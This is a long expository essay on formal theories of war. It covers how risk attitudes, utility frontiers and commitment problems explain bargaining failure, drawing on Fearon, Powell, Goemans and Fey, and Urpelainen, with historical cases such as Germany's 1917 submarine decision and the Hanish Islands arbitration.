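In an early theory of war, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita dealt with the lack of a scale by spacing the outcomes evenly, with losing at one end, the status quo in the middle, and winning at the other end. If losing is worth 0 to a leader, the status quo 0.6, and winning 1, the leader's utility curve is concave and the leader counts as risk-averse. O'Neill points out that an analyst could just as well split defeat into losing badly, losing, and losing indecisively. Indecisive defeat is then the middle of five outcomes, and if it is worth 0.2, the same leader counts as risk-acceptant.

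In the 1998 version of the argument, O'Neill still accepted that territory has a suitable scale. According to Gottfried and Trager, by the published 2001 version O'Neill had concluded that risk preferences do not apply to territory either, partly because portions of equal size are unlikely to have the same value. Gottfried and Trager give the example of Hitler, who, if risk-averse, should have got more satisfaction from the first half of Czechoslovakia than from the second. But the half with the border fortifications was not equivalent to the half without them, so the comparison depends on which half came first.

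The order in which A receives territory can determine whether its utility is convex or concave, even when its preferences and the map stay the same. In a dispute over four districts of equal area, for example, three are farmland worth 0.1 each to A, and the fourth has a port and is worth 0.7. If A receives the farmland first, its utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 and then jumps to 1, which is convex. If A receives the port first, its utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 to 1, which is concave.

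Now suppose B values the districts exactly as A does. If A receives the farmland first, B keeps the port until last. The first district B holds is then the port, worth 0.7, and each of the others adds 0.1, so B's curve is concave. Their utilities add up to 1 at every division. Provided they can also share the port's revenue in any proportion, they can always settle, as two risk-neutral states could, even though A's utility is convex over square miles.

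Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, partly solves the problem of units by defining risk aversion from a person's order of preference alone, without numbers. This definition agrees with the usual one, based on concave utility, once the stake is measured on an appropriate scale, which in general is not money. International disputes might also have such a scale, but to find it we would need to know how a government ranks whole bundles of territory, prestige and alliances.

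O'Neill proposes a test that needs no such scale. A person chooses between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of getting both a car and a boat or getting neither. The second gives an even chance of getting only the car or only the boat. The chance of getting each item is one half in both gambles, so it doesn't matter whether the person prefers the car or the boat. Someone who chooses the first gamble is risk-acceptant.

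If we replace the car and the boat with two provinces, the test resembles the choice between a war for everything and a settlement that gives each state one province. Suppose two identical states value the provinces equally. If neither is risk-acceptant on this test, one province is worth at least half as much as two, so both prefer the settlement to a costly war at even odds. If both are risk-acceptant, one province is worth less than half as much as two, and both may prefer war.

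### A test that needs no unit

Whether a bargaining range exists does not depend on how anyone measures the stake. Each peaceful division gives A some utility and B some utility, and these pairs are enough to decide the question. Let f(a) be the most utility B can get from a division that gives A utility a, so that the graph of f is the utility frontier. Let WA and WB be the two war values, and assume that neither is negative. The derivation has three steps:

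1. A rejects every division that gives it less than WA.
2. The more A gets, the less is left for B. Of the divisions A accepts, B's favourite therefore gives A exactly WA and gives B f(WA).
3. If f(WA) is at least WB, both sides accept this division. If f(WA) is less than WB, B rejects it, along with every other division that A accepts.

A settlement therefore exists exactly when f(WA) ≥ WB. On a graph, the bargaining range is empty when the point (WA, WB) lies outside the utility frontier. This test is equivalent to comparing the two sides' minimum acceptable shares, but it uses only utilities. Measuring the stake in other units doesn't change these utilities, and rescaling a side's utility doesn't change the result, because the frontier and the war values move together.

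An analyst can even measure the stake by A's own utility. A's utility then equals its share, so A is risk-neutral by definition. Take the earlier pair of states with utility x², even odds and a cost of 0.2 each. An even split of the territory gives A 0.25 and B 0.75 in the new unit. B still values its half of the territory at 0.25, so it now looks far more risk-acceptant than before.

The frontier is still f(a) = (1 − √a)². If A gets its war value of 0.3, B can get at most about 0.20, less than its own war value of 0.3. Changing the unit makes A risk-neutral, but there is still no deal that both states would accept over war.

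The shape of the frontier depends on the preferences of both sides. According to *Negotiation Strategies under Sigmoid Preferences*, Mumpower showed this in 1991 by working through pairs of linear, concave and convex preferences.

Even if we know the frontier, we also need each side's chance of winning to tell whether a settlement exists. Suppose again that war is costless, A has utility x² and B has utility √x. At even odds they can settle. If A's chance of winning is only 30 percent, A needs 0.55 of the stake and B needs 0.49, which add up to more than the whole, so they cannot settle. A settlement exists only if A's chance is at least about 38 percent.

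O'Neill also has a relative definition of risk attitude, which plots one party's utility against the other's for similar outcomes, such as victory for A and victory for B. The shape of the curve shows which party is more risk-acceptant. The curve is a straight line when their attitudes are equal, whether both states have utility x² or both are risk-neutral. But only the risk-neutral pair is sure of a settlement when war is costly. The utility frontier distinguishes the two pairs because it matches the two sides' utilities for the same division.

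O'Neill's objection is therefore a good reason to use the word "risk-acceptant" carefully, but it does not rule out the wars the word is meant to explain. It applies equally to Fearon's assumption that states are risk-averse or risk-neutral. A theorist who accepts the objection can restate that assumption as the claim that war values never lie outside the utility frontier. The rarity of compulsive gamblers is some evidence for this claim, but the claim is about pairs of states and the costs of war between them, as well as the character of individual leaders.

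### Power and the chance of war

A well-known result about military power also depends on both states' attitudes to risk. In Fearon's model, state A makes state B a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing B's cost of war, and both states are risk-neutral. As long as A's best demand carries some risk of war and falls short of the whole stake, the chance of war is the same however strong A is.

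In the earlier annexation example, with A as Nation 1, a 0.4 chance of winning led A to demand 0.8 of the stake, with a 40 percent chance of war. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.5, its demand rises to 0.9. B's prospects in war worsen by the same amount, so B is just as likely to accept as before.

It is tempting to credit this result to risk neutrality, but the chance of war can also stay the same when a state's utility is curved. The table repeats the calculation for three pairs of states, with the same costs:

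| Utility functions | A's chance of winning 0.3 | A's chance of winning 0.4 | A's chance of winning 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both x | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A x^1.2, B x | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Both √x | 9% | 5% | 0.4% |

With a mildly risk-acceptant A and a risk-neutral B, the chance of war is higher but still barely responds to power. With two risk-averse states, the chance of war falls sharply as A grows stronger, even though A demands more. As A's demand rises, each further increase adds less to A's utility and takes more from B's, so A has less reason to risk a refusal.

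Risk neutrality does not guarantee the result either. In the example with two risk-neutral states, the chance of war is half the difference between the two sides' combined expected gains from fighting and A's cost. When war is a lottery for a fixed prize, these gains always add to 1, because one side's chance of winning rises by as much as the other's falls.

This need not be true if each side chooses how much effort to put into war. Evenly matched states then fight hardest and use up more of what they are fighting over. In a standard model of such a contest, if A's effort is half as effective as B's, war is worth 0.11 to A and 0.44 to B, before A's fixed cost of 0.2 and B's unknown cost. If their efforts are equally effective, war is worth 0.25 to each. Making A as effective as B lowers the combined value of war from 0.56 to 0.5 and the chance of war from about 18 to 15 percent, even though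 both states are risk-neutral.

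## The case that rational leaders fight because they are risk-acceptant

Fearon's compulsive gambler takes risks by temperament. Goemans and Fey (*Journal of Politics*, 2009) argue that leaders can also become risk-acceptant because of the position they hold. Their leaders have no taste for gambling and care only about staying in office. A leader who expects to lose office under the likely terms of peace prefers a war that might prevent this, even when both sides agree on the war's average outcome.

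### From keeping office to an S-shaped curve

Two countries, A and B, are in a dispute, and x is the share of the stake that A ends up with. In each country a "selectorate" of n people decides whether the leader stays in power. Goemans and Fey derive the leader's utility for each outcome in four steps:

1. Each member of the selectorate supports the leader with some probability, which rises with the country's share. In A this probability is x.
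2. The leader stays in office if more than half of the members support them.
3. Office is worth 1 to the leader and losing it is worth 0. The leader's expected utility is therefore the chance of staying in office.
4. On average nx members support A's leader, but the actual number varies by chance. For a large selectorate, the chance of a majority is approximately Φ[√n(x − 1/2)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability.

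(A more exact approximation roughly doubles the number in the brackets when x is near a half. This makes the curve steeper but keeps its shape.) With 200 people in the selectorate, the formula gives these results:

| A's share of the stake | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A's leader stays in office | 2% | 8% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 98% |

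Raising the country's share of the stake from 40 to 45 percent adds 16 percentage points to the leader's chance of survival, and raising it from 45 to 50 adds 26. Above 50 percent, the gains shrink again, which gives the leader's utility curve its S-shape. Nobody in this model enjoys risk, and each person's support rises in a straight line with the country's share. The curve bends only because a leader with slightly less than a majority loses everything.

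A larger selectorate sharpens the threshold. With 2,000 members, a 45 percent share gives the leader only about a 1 percent chance of staying, compared with 24 percent in the example above. Goemans and Fey therefore suspect that leaders who answer to more people are more risk-seeking when they are losing and more risk-averse when they are winning. They leave the comparison of democracies and autocracies to later research.

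### Gambles with a fixed average

In the model, both leaders know the conflict's expected outcome, x0, and can choose how much risk to add. A gamble is any lottery over outcomes that averages x0. A general can create one by stripping troops from one part of the front to try to break through at another, which might win the battle or let the enemy through. A government can try an untested weapon or start a limited war that might grow into a larger one.

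A leader may choose a gamble because they are drawn to risk or because they expect it to turn out better on average. Comparing options with the same average outcome rules out the second reason. A risk-neutral leader would be indifferent between them, so a leader who prefers the riskier one does so only because of the shape of their utility curve.

Suppose A's leader expects to end up with 40 percent of the stake, which means an 8 percent chance of staying in office. A risky offensive would have a 65 percent chance of winning 61.5 percent of the stake and a 35 percent chance of losing everything. The average is still 40 percent, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises to 62 percent. Total defeat is hardly worse for this leader than getting 40 percent, because the leader would very likely lose power either way.

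The leader's best gamble ends in either the worst outcome or 61.5 percent of the stake. Goemans and Fey find it by drawing the lowest concave curve that never falls below the leader's S-shaped utility curve. This concave curve begins as a straight line whose ends are the gamble's two results, and it touches the utility curve at 61.5 percent. Goemans and Fey also prove that a leader never needs a gamble with more than two possible results. A leader who expects 70 percent of the stake is already on the concave part of the utility curve and has no reason to gamble.

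### The offer and the reply

In the two-stage game, A's leader first either offers B a settlement or chooses a gamble. B's leader can accept an offer, or reject it and choose a gamble. If A's leader gambles, B's leader can add risk but cannot remove any. Each leader knows the other's preferences, and war costs nothing.

B's selectorate may care more or less about the dispute than A's. Its members support their leader with probability α(1 − x), where 1 − x is B's share, so the smaller α is, the larger the share the leader needs for the same chance of support. Goemans and Fey interpret a small α as meaning that B's selectorate cares more.

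The result, their Theorem 1, holds for large selectorates and depends on whether the expected outcome would keep B's leader in office:

- If it would, B's leader rejects anything worse than x0 and adds no risk. A's leader then picks the gamble that suits them best. This means war if the expected outcome would cost A's leader their office. If both leaders are safe, A's best "gamble" is to take x0 for certain.
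- If it would not, B's leader will gamble unless A's leader offers enough to prevent it. A's leader makes an acceptable offer if α is greater than 1, and lets B gamble if α is less than 1.

The condition on α arises because A's leader needs half of the stake for an even chance of staying in office, while B's leader needs 1/(2α). When α is below 1, these shares add up to more than the whole stake, so no division gives both leaders at least an even chance. When α is above 1, some division does.

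The table shows the theorem's second case when each selectorate has 200 members and A's expected share of the stake is 80 percent. In all three columns, B's leader has almost no chance of staying in office without a gamble.

| | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's leader's chance of staying in office after gambling | 23% | 31% | 39% |
| Smallest share that B's leader accepts instead | 60% | 46% | 38% |
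| A's leader's chance of staying after giving that share | 8% | 69% | 95% |
| A's leader's chance of staying if B gambles | 76% | 69% | 82% |

When α is 0.75, B's leader demands at least 60 percent of the stake, although B can expect only 20 percent from the conflict. Accepting that demand would almost certainly end the career of A's leader, who does much better by letting B gamble and hoping the gamble fails. A's leader would need about 55 percent to do as well as under B's gamble, so the two minimum shares add up to about 115 percent and no division satisfies both leaders. When α is 1.25, the minimums add up to about 95 percent, and the leaders settle.

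### What prevents a settlement

War can occur in this model without private information. Goemans and Fey suggest that their game also describes two sides that have fought long enough to reveal their strength and tolerance for losses. In the model, such countries may still fight on with riskier tactics, whereas the usual view is that they should be able to make peace because they now agree about how the war will go.

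Goemans and Fey assume that war has no costs, which is unrealistic and makes a settlement harder to reach. They argue that the leader who gambles strictly prefers to do so, so the result would still hold if war were costly. This is clearly right for small costs, but the theorem does not show how large the costs could be. The costs would also matter to these leaders only if the selectorate blamed whoever was in power for them. Goemans and Fey therefore show why two rational leaders might fight, but not that two of Fearon's unitary states would.

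The obstacle to peace is a commitment problem between each leader and voters at home. Voters would do better if they could promise to keep in office a leader who inherited a losing position and accepted modest terms, because that leader would have no reason to gamble. But once the bad outcome arrives, voters have no reason to honor the promise, and the leader knows this. Powell also traces such wars to a commitment problem, but between the two states.

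### Germany's gamble in January 1917

This model is hard to test statistically because a test requires detailed knowledge of what leaders expected and wanted. Goemans and Fey instead follow one decision through the documents. On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without the limits they had observed until then. The campaign began on 1 February, and on 2 April President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

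On 18 December 1916, Wilson invited all the warring governments to state their peace terms. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, answered the next day by demanding "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees." The main guarantee was the destruction of Prussian militarism and the removal of the military caste that ruled Germany. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse.

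In the model's terms, Britain is A, which expects to win, and Germany is B, whose leaders would lose office under the expected outcome. Goemans and Fey look for evidence on four points.

The first is that the outcome mattered more to the survival of Germany's leaders than to that of Britain's. The Socialists had become the largest party in the German parliament before the war, and the conservative elite refused to share power with them. The elite hoped to reward the population with annexed land for settlers and with indemnities that would make higher taxes unnecessary. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that an "insufficient peace" would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could instead reward workers by letting more of them vote, and the act they passed in 1918 more than doubled the electorate.

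Both sides also expected Germany to do badly. Erich Ludendorff, who largely directed the German war effort with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that "if the war lasted our defeat seemed inevitable." General William Robertson, head of the British army's general staff, assured Lloyd George that Britain could win, though not in 1917.

Third, the British knew the gamble was likely. Germany had resumed restricted submarine warfare in October, with worrying success. On 28 December the cabinet learned that an unrestricted campaign would probably begin in March, but it still did not offer better terms.

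The submarine campaign also made both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. German naval leaders thought they could weaken Britain enough to force it to negotiate before American troops arrived. But Germany's ambassador in Washington had warned repeatedly that the campaign would bring the United States into the war, and Hindenburg wrote on 8 January, "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions." Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing bet on Germany's existence as a great power. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what he expected to happen by autumn without the submarines, with Germany exhausted and begging for peace.

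This last exchange is good evidence that German leaders knew they were taking a desperate risk, but as O'Neill pointed out, a risky choice alone does not show risk acceptance. Nobody wrote down an estimate of the average outcome with and without the campaign. If Ludendorff thought defeat was almost certain without the campaign, a risk-neutral leader might have chosen it too. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign was not simply the better strategy, and cite warnings that its failure would make Germany's defeat worse. Several of these warnings came from opponents of the campaign, such as the interior minister Karl Helfferich, while its advocates were more hopeful.

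The elite's fear of an "insufficient peace" is better evidence of the shape of its utility. The historian Hans Gatzke concluded that most beneficiaries of the regime feared losing their privileges at least as much as military defeat. If so, a moderate settlement was worth little more to them than losing the war, the pattern that convex utility describes. Researchers need more direct measurements, such as the Arctic survey experiment by Gottfried and Trager, to assess how common such preferences are in general.

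Goemans and Fey find little support for other explanations. Germany had little new to signal by launching the campaign, since it had already done so in February 1915 and March 1916 and backed down both times under American pressure. They also find no sign that German leaders had suddenly stopped trusting Germany's enemies to keep a peace. At the end of 1916 Germany was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, over the army's objections, although this would have made Germany harder to defend against a later attack. Its new demands were mostly for land and money to pay off its own population.

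They examine the second explanation only from the German side, though. Lloyd George demanded guarantees and the removal of the military caste that he blamed for the war, which suggests that the British government did not trust the existing German regime to keep a peace. The refusal to offer acceptable terms may therefore have come from a commitment problem between the two states, even if the German gamble came from domestic politics.

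Goemans and Fey do not claim that one case can replace a test on many wars. They chose this one partly because the gamble arguably decided the course of history, so it cannot show how often leaders gamble for such reasons. The leaders in this case also took their new risk in the third year of a war. The theorem also covers the start of a war, but its application there rests on the model, not on this case. They suggest that the same mechanism may have brought the United States into the Second World War, through Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, but they do not trace that decision in the same way.

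### Voters who cannot judge the decision

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain why a leader might prolong a hopeless war. In their model, voters know much less than the leader about the conflict. They cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision that went badly or a reckless one, so they have to judge the leader by the result. As a result, they sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible choice.

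Voters can deter adventurous leaders from starting foolish wars by punishing defeat, but this also gives a losing leader a reason to keep fighting. Suppose that if the leader makes peace now, the country loses 20 units and the leader certainly loses office. If the war continues, the country has a 10 percent chance of recovering everything, which would save the leader, and a 90 percent chance of losing 40 units. The country's average loss from continuing is 36 units. Informed voters would stop the war, but the leader fights on, because a 10 percent chance of staying in power is better than none. Downs and Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection."

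Goemans and Fey reach a similar result with a selectorate that has no information problem. Their leaders also all want the same thing, unlike the adventurous and timid types in Downs and Rocke's earlier model. If Downs and Rocke are right, voters who could see why a leader had accepted poor terms would have less reason to punish the decision, and the leader would have less reason to gamble. In the Goemans and Fey model, better information would not reduce the leader's reason to gamble, because support depends only on the outcome.

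Goemans and Fey assume this dependence, while Downs and Rocke derive it from the voters' ignorance. It is plausible for Germany in 1917, where the elite expected workers to demand a reward for their sacrifices whether or not continuing the war had been wise. It is less plausible where voters mainly want a competent leader and can recognise one who has made the best of a bad position.

### Risk-taking when a settlement exists

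Risk-acceptant leaders can fight because no division satisfies both of them. Tarar showed that a greater willingness to take risks can also lead to war when a bargaining range exists, if the side making an offer does not know what the other will accept.

The earlier annexation example showed that war becomes more likely when Nation 1, which makes the demand, is more risk-acceptant. The same is true of Nation 2, which responds to the demand. Suppose that Nation 1 is risk-neutral and Nation 2's utility is its share raised to the power r. When r rises from 1 to 1.2, the chance of war rises from 40 to 47 percent. Nation 2 now values a sure share less, so it refuses the demand at some cost levels where it would have accepted before. Nation 1's best demand hardly changes, because it would have to give up a lot to avoid war in those cases.

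Tarar adds that uncertainty about the other side's attitude to risk can itself lead to war. In the $100 game with even odds and a war cost of 0.2, a risk-neutral opponent will settle for $30, but an opponent whose utility is the square of its share needs $54.77. A risk-neutral player who knows which opponent it faces can reach a settlement with either. If it does not know, it can demand $45.23, which both would accept, or $70, which only the risk-neutral opponent would accept. The larger demand is better on average if the chance that the opponent is risk-neutral is above about 38 percent. The player then knowingly accepts a risk of war, as Fearon's player did when it was unsure of the opponent's costs.

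Hwang's *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (2025) extends this to bargaining that never ends and uses it to explain brinkmanship, the strategy of risking a disaster to get a better deal. In each round, a proposer makes an offer and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing for that round, as a strike or a trade war might. Neither side knows how much the other needs from a deal.

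Suppose, for example, that a deal is worth 12 to the proposer in each round, before any payment to the vetoer. A weak vetoer would accept any payment above 0, and a strong one needs 10. The proposer can pay 10 in every round and keep 2, since both types accept 10. Or it can start with a lower offer to find out whether the vetoer is weak. If the vetoer accepts, the proposer pays it almost nothing from then on.

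The weak vetoer knows this, so it demands compensation for revealing its weakness. Suppose that all the later rounds together matter as much to both players as the present one, and that the vetoer thinks there is an even chance that the proposer is able to give 10. By rejecting the first offer, a weak vetoer appears strong and gains an even chance of receiving 10 in every later round, which is worth 5. It will therefore reject any first offer below 5. If later rounds mattered twice as much as the present one, it would want 10, and the proposer could learn nothing by offering less. Hwang uses this effect to explain why brinkmanship so often fails.

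In the first version of the example, the proposer loses 2 if the low offer fails. If it succeeds, the proposer gains 5 in the first round and the equivalent of 10 later. A risk-neutral proposer therefore makes the offer if it thinks the chance that the vetoer is weak is above about 12 percent. If the chance is only 5 percent, only a risk-acceptant proposer would make it. Hwang proves more generally that, where the other conditions allow brinkmanship, the proposer engages in it if its risk aversion is below a certain level. That level depends on the circumstances, and a proposer can be below it without being risk-acceptant.

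The vetoer can protect itself by announcing that it will not consider any offer below a certain level, as a union might do by refusing to discuss wages under $10 an hour. This works if the proposer can probably afford to meet the condition and the vetoer cannot easily change it. A union that lowered its minimum to $9 the next day would only show that it was already bargaining.

Hwang's model fits repeated crises better than wars that decide the whole stake. A rejected offer sets both players back one round, after which the proposer knows more and can make a better offer. In Fearon's model, war is a costly lottery, and the loser has nothing left to bargain over.

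## The case that risk acceptance is a commitment problem

Goemans and Fey trace some wars to a promise that voters cannot credibly make to their leader. Powell argues that wars between risk-acceptant states have a similar cause, even when each state acts as a single decision-maker. However much two states like risk, some agreement always exists that both prefer to war, but they fight because neither can trust the other to keep it.

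### A lottery without the war

Powell starts with a territory that two states cannot divide, like the single banknote in the earlier example. If fighting would destroy a fraction d of its value, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Drawing lots at the same odds is worth p and 1 − p, so both prefer it to war. An indivisible stake therefore does not explain war by itself, because we still need to know why the two sides do not agree to the draw.

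The same reasoning applies to risk-acceptant states, a point Powell credits to Fearon in a footnote. Convex utility lowers the value only of partial shares, and neither war nor an all-or-nothing lottery produces partial shares. A costless lottery with the same odds of winning as war is therefore worth p to A and 1 − p to B, whatever the shape of their utility curves, while war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

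The odds of the draw can differ from the odds of war. A draw that gives A the whole stake with probability q is worth q to A and 1 − q to B, so both prefer it to war if q is between p − cA and p + cB. This is the same interval as the bargaining range of two risk-neutral states, except that the sides bargain over a probability instead of a share. In the earlier $100 game, where both players have utility x² and war costs each 0.2, no split of the money is better than war for both, but any draw that gives A between a 30 and a 70 percent chance of winning the $100 is.

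A much stronger side may refuse to settle a dispute with a fair coin toss. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, model a contest for a prize worth 100, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its strength and on how much it spends. If one side is four times as strong as the other, each spends 16 and the stronger side wins 80 percent of the time. The contest is then worth 64 to the stronger side and 4 to the weaker. The stronger side would refuse a fair coin toss, which is worth only 50, but both would accept a toss that gave the stronger side an 80 percent chance. In a laboratory test, players fought less when they had the option of a binding toss of a fair coin, especially when their strengths were similar.

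Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute. Two firms will choose binding arbitration over a trial if their chances of winning are about the same in both, because arbitration is cheaper. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway. States are in this position because no authority can hold them to the result of a lottery. Powell therefore classes wars over indivisible stakes and wars between risk-acceptant states as commitment problems, and counts "two, not three" rationalist explanations of war: information problems and commitment problems.

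### After the draw

Powell shows that the draw is better than war for both sides before it takes place. Whether the loser would accept the result is a separate question, and the answer follows from the empty bargaining range:

1. Suppose that no division of the stake satisfies both sides. For every share x, either A prefers war to x or B prefers war to 1 − x.
2. Any peaceful draw ends in some division. It may give one side everything, or it may choose between less extreme shares.
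3. If the draw has not changed the odds or the costs of war, each side's war value is the same as before.
4. Whatever the result, at least one side therefore prefers war to accepting it.

In the $100 game, the loser of a coin toss gets nothing and would rather fight, since war is still worth 0.3. The same is true if the winner gets $70 and the loser $30, because $30 is worth only 0.09 to the loser. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to toss the coin. The loser could also demand another toss instead of fighting. The winner would agree, since a new toss is worth 0.5 and war is worth 0.3. But the next loser could make the same demand, so no toss would be final.

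A draw can be self-enforcing if every possible result lies within the bargaining range. But then the states could also have settled on a fixed division, so they do not need the draw to avoid war.

Disarming the loser would solve the problem. In the $100 game, the loser would accept the result if its chance of winning a war fell from 50 to 20 percent, because war would then be worth nothing to it. But the loser would have to give up its weapons after learning that it had lost, when it would rather use them. If both sides disarmed equally before the draw, the loser would still have an even chance of winning a war. They could hand their weapons to a neutral party, but that party would then be the enforcer that states lack. War avoids this difficulty because it both decides who gets the stake and disarms the loser, which in Powell's model ceases to exist.

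The stake may be a source of military strength, such as a mountain pass or a fortified border. If neither side held it before the draw, the winner could take possession at once, and the loser's odds of winning a war might fall far enough to make fighting pointless. This does not work if the loser already holds the stake, because it would have to give up its advantage voluntarily.

### Arbitration between states

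Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, argues that states already use something like a costless lottery when they submit disputes to arbitration. The states in such disputes often have convex utility, which Urpelainen calls increasing returns. A small island, for instance, may be worth much more whole than divided, so each state would rather have a chance at all of it than a guaranteed share. Arbitration offers that chance because neither state can be sure how the tribunal will rule.

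This would explain why arbitrators seldom impose a compromise. Of 451 arbitrations between states from 1789 to 1990, 225 had a clear winner and only 30 ended in a clear compromise. In the rest, the result was unclear or unavailable, or the tribunal made no award. But tribunals usually decide legal claims, and the law may favour one side. Urpelainen replies that states choose the terms of an arbitration and could ask for a compromise if they wanted one.

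States may also have domestic reasons to use a tribunal. *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (2002) links governments' decisions to arbitrate territorial disputes with their inability to get concessions accepted at home. A government in this position might choose arbitration even if its utility were concave. The one-sided awards are therefore only weak evidence that the states were risk-acceptant.

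In Urpelainen's model, reputation enforces the result. A state that defies an award is penalized because other states will refuse to arbitrate with it in future. For the two risk-acceptant players in the $100 game, the penalty would have to be at least 0.3 for the loser of an all-or-nothing toss to accept the result. If the draw left the loser with about $28, a penalty of about 0.22 would be enough. With any smaller penalty, no draw is both attractive enough for the players to enter and fair enough for the loser to accept. The penalty would therefore have to exceed the cost of war, which is 0.2. Urpelainen accordingly expects arbitration to be most common where the stake is small relative to the cost of fighting, and states to settle their most important disputes by other means.

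Urpelainen's main case is the dispute between Eritrea and Yemen over the Hanish Islands in the Red Sea. Eritrea seized the islands in 1995 after three days of fighting with a small Yemeni force. Bilateral talks failed, and in October 1996 the two states agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded the main islands to Yemen in 1998, and Eritrea promptly withdrew its troops.

The case shows that a state will sometimes give up everything it fought for, but not that a draw works when the bargaining range is empty. Urpelainen argues that by 1996 the burden of fighting had become too great for either side. Yemen had a border dispute with Saudi Arabia, and Eritrea faced an armed opposition at home. If Eritrea would rather have lost the islands than fought for them, war was worth zero or less to it, and it would have accepted any settlement. Eritrea invaded in 1995, when the burden of fighting was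 light.

### Shifts in power

A change in the balance of power after the draw could make its result hold. In the usual commitment problem, such a change instead prevents a settlement. Powell shows that this happens when the change is too large and too fast for the stronger side to be compensated in advance.

In Powell's model, two states divide a stake that yields one unit of benefit in each period. They value a unit in the next period at δ, a number below 1, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Let M1(t) and M2(t) be what each state can secure by fighting at time t. State 1 is weak now but will soon be stronger, and it wants to persuade State 2 not to attack:

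1. The most that State 1 can give up now is the whole of this period's benefit, which is 1.
2. State 1 cannot credibly promise to accept less than M1(t+1) later, because by then it could get that much by fighting. State 2 can therefore count on at most B − M1(t+1) from the next period onwards, which is worth δ[B − M1(t+1)] today.
3. State 2 attacks if M2(t) is greater than 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

Since 1 + δB equals B, this rearranges to Powell's condition for war:

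δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side measures how much State 1's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what is left of the stake after each state has received as much as it could get by fighting. War breaks out when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and the states care about the future almost as much as the present. If State 1's chance of winning will rise by Δ, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the rise must be more than 25 percentage points. Powell derives the same threshold for wars caused by first-strike advantages, where Δ is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it attacks and if it is attacked. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in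 power.

If the balance of power is steady, Δ is zero and the condition never holds, so two risk-neutral states settle, but two risk-acceptant states may still fight. Powell's condition does not cover their war because it assumes that whatever one side gives up is an equal gain for the other, which is not true when states have convex utility. An even split of the $100 is worth 0.25 to each player, or 0.5 in total, while the two war values add up to 0.6. So although Powell describes both kinds of war as commitment problems, the condition that explains the usual kind does not explain wars between risk-acceptant states.

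### Which factor causes the war

Suppose that power is steady, both sides know everything relevant, and war is costly but cheap enough that two convex states have no acceptable division. What happens depends on the states' preferences and on whether anyone can enforce an agreement:

| | No enforcer | An enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Two risk-neutral states | They divide the stake | They divide the stake |
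| Two risk-acceptant states | War | They draw lots |

War requires both risk acceptance and the absence of an enforcer, so removing either one prevents it. One reason to call risk acceptance the cause is that all states lack an enforcer, including those that settle their disputes, so the pair that fights is distinguished by its preferences. Fearon uses similar reasoning against the claim that anarchy explains war. Powell also warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if different cases have only anarchy in common, and hopes that a few general mechanisms will account for many wars.

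But preventive wars also need two conditions. If "risk-neutral" in the table were replaced with "steady power" and "risk-acceptant" with "rapidly shifting power", the result would be the same, except that the states in the last cell would sign a long-term treaty instead of drawing lots. Scholars still call preventive war a commitment problem, so by the same standard, wars between risk-acceptant states are commitment problems too, with convex utility in place of the shift in power.

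A commitment problem can arise without a shift in power. Powell gives the example of two states that can deter each other only by spending heavily on weapons forever. Suppose each spends a tenth of their combined resources on its military, leaving 80 percent for everything else. If war would destroy 15 percent, the winner could disarm and keep 85 percent, so at least one of two patient states expects to do better by fighting. Both could gain by agreeing to disarm, but neither can trust the other to do it. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of indefinitely staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". Risk acceptance could also create a commitment problem without a shift in power.

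Urpelainen agrees that convex utility creates a commitment problem but keeps it separate from other commitment problems because it calls for a different remedy. States that fear a broken promise should normally agree on a compromise that reflects their relative strength and commit to it publicly, since a one-sided result gives the loser more reason to break the agreement. But if their utility is convex, both states may reject a compromise.

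Whether risk acceptance counts as a commitment problem also depends on which peaceful outcomes a rationalist explanation must consider. In Fearon's formal model, these are the possible divisions of the stake. If no division is acceptable to both sides, the states have not missed a bargain, and risk acceptance fully explains the war. If the outcomes also include lotteries over the stake, there is a peaceful outcome that both states prefer to war, and only their inability to commit to the result explains why they fight.

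Fearon counts lotteries when dismissing indivisibility as a cause of war, so it would be inconsistent to ignore them for risk-acceptant states. Powell is therefore right, on Fearon's definition, that risk acceptance is not a third explanation alongside information and commitment. But a theorist who takes the lack of an enforcer for granted still needs to know the states' attitudes to risk to predict when war will occur.

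The difference matters when historians explain a particular war. Powell argues that lack of information did not cause the war between Britain and Germany, because Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." In Powell's reading, the most that Britain would concede was less than the least that Hitler would accept. A rapid shift in power could produce such a gap, but so could convex utility on Hitler's side, and calling the war a commitment problem would not settle which of the two was responsible.

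### Side payments and linked issues

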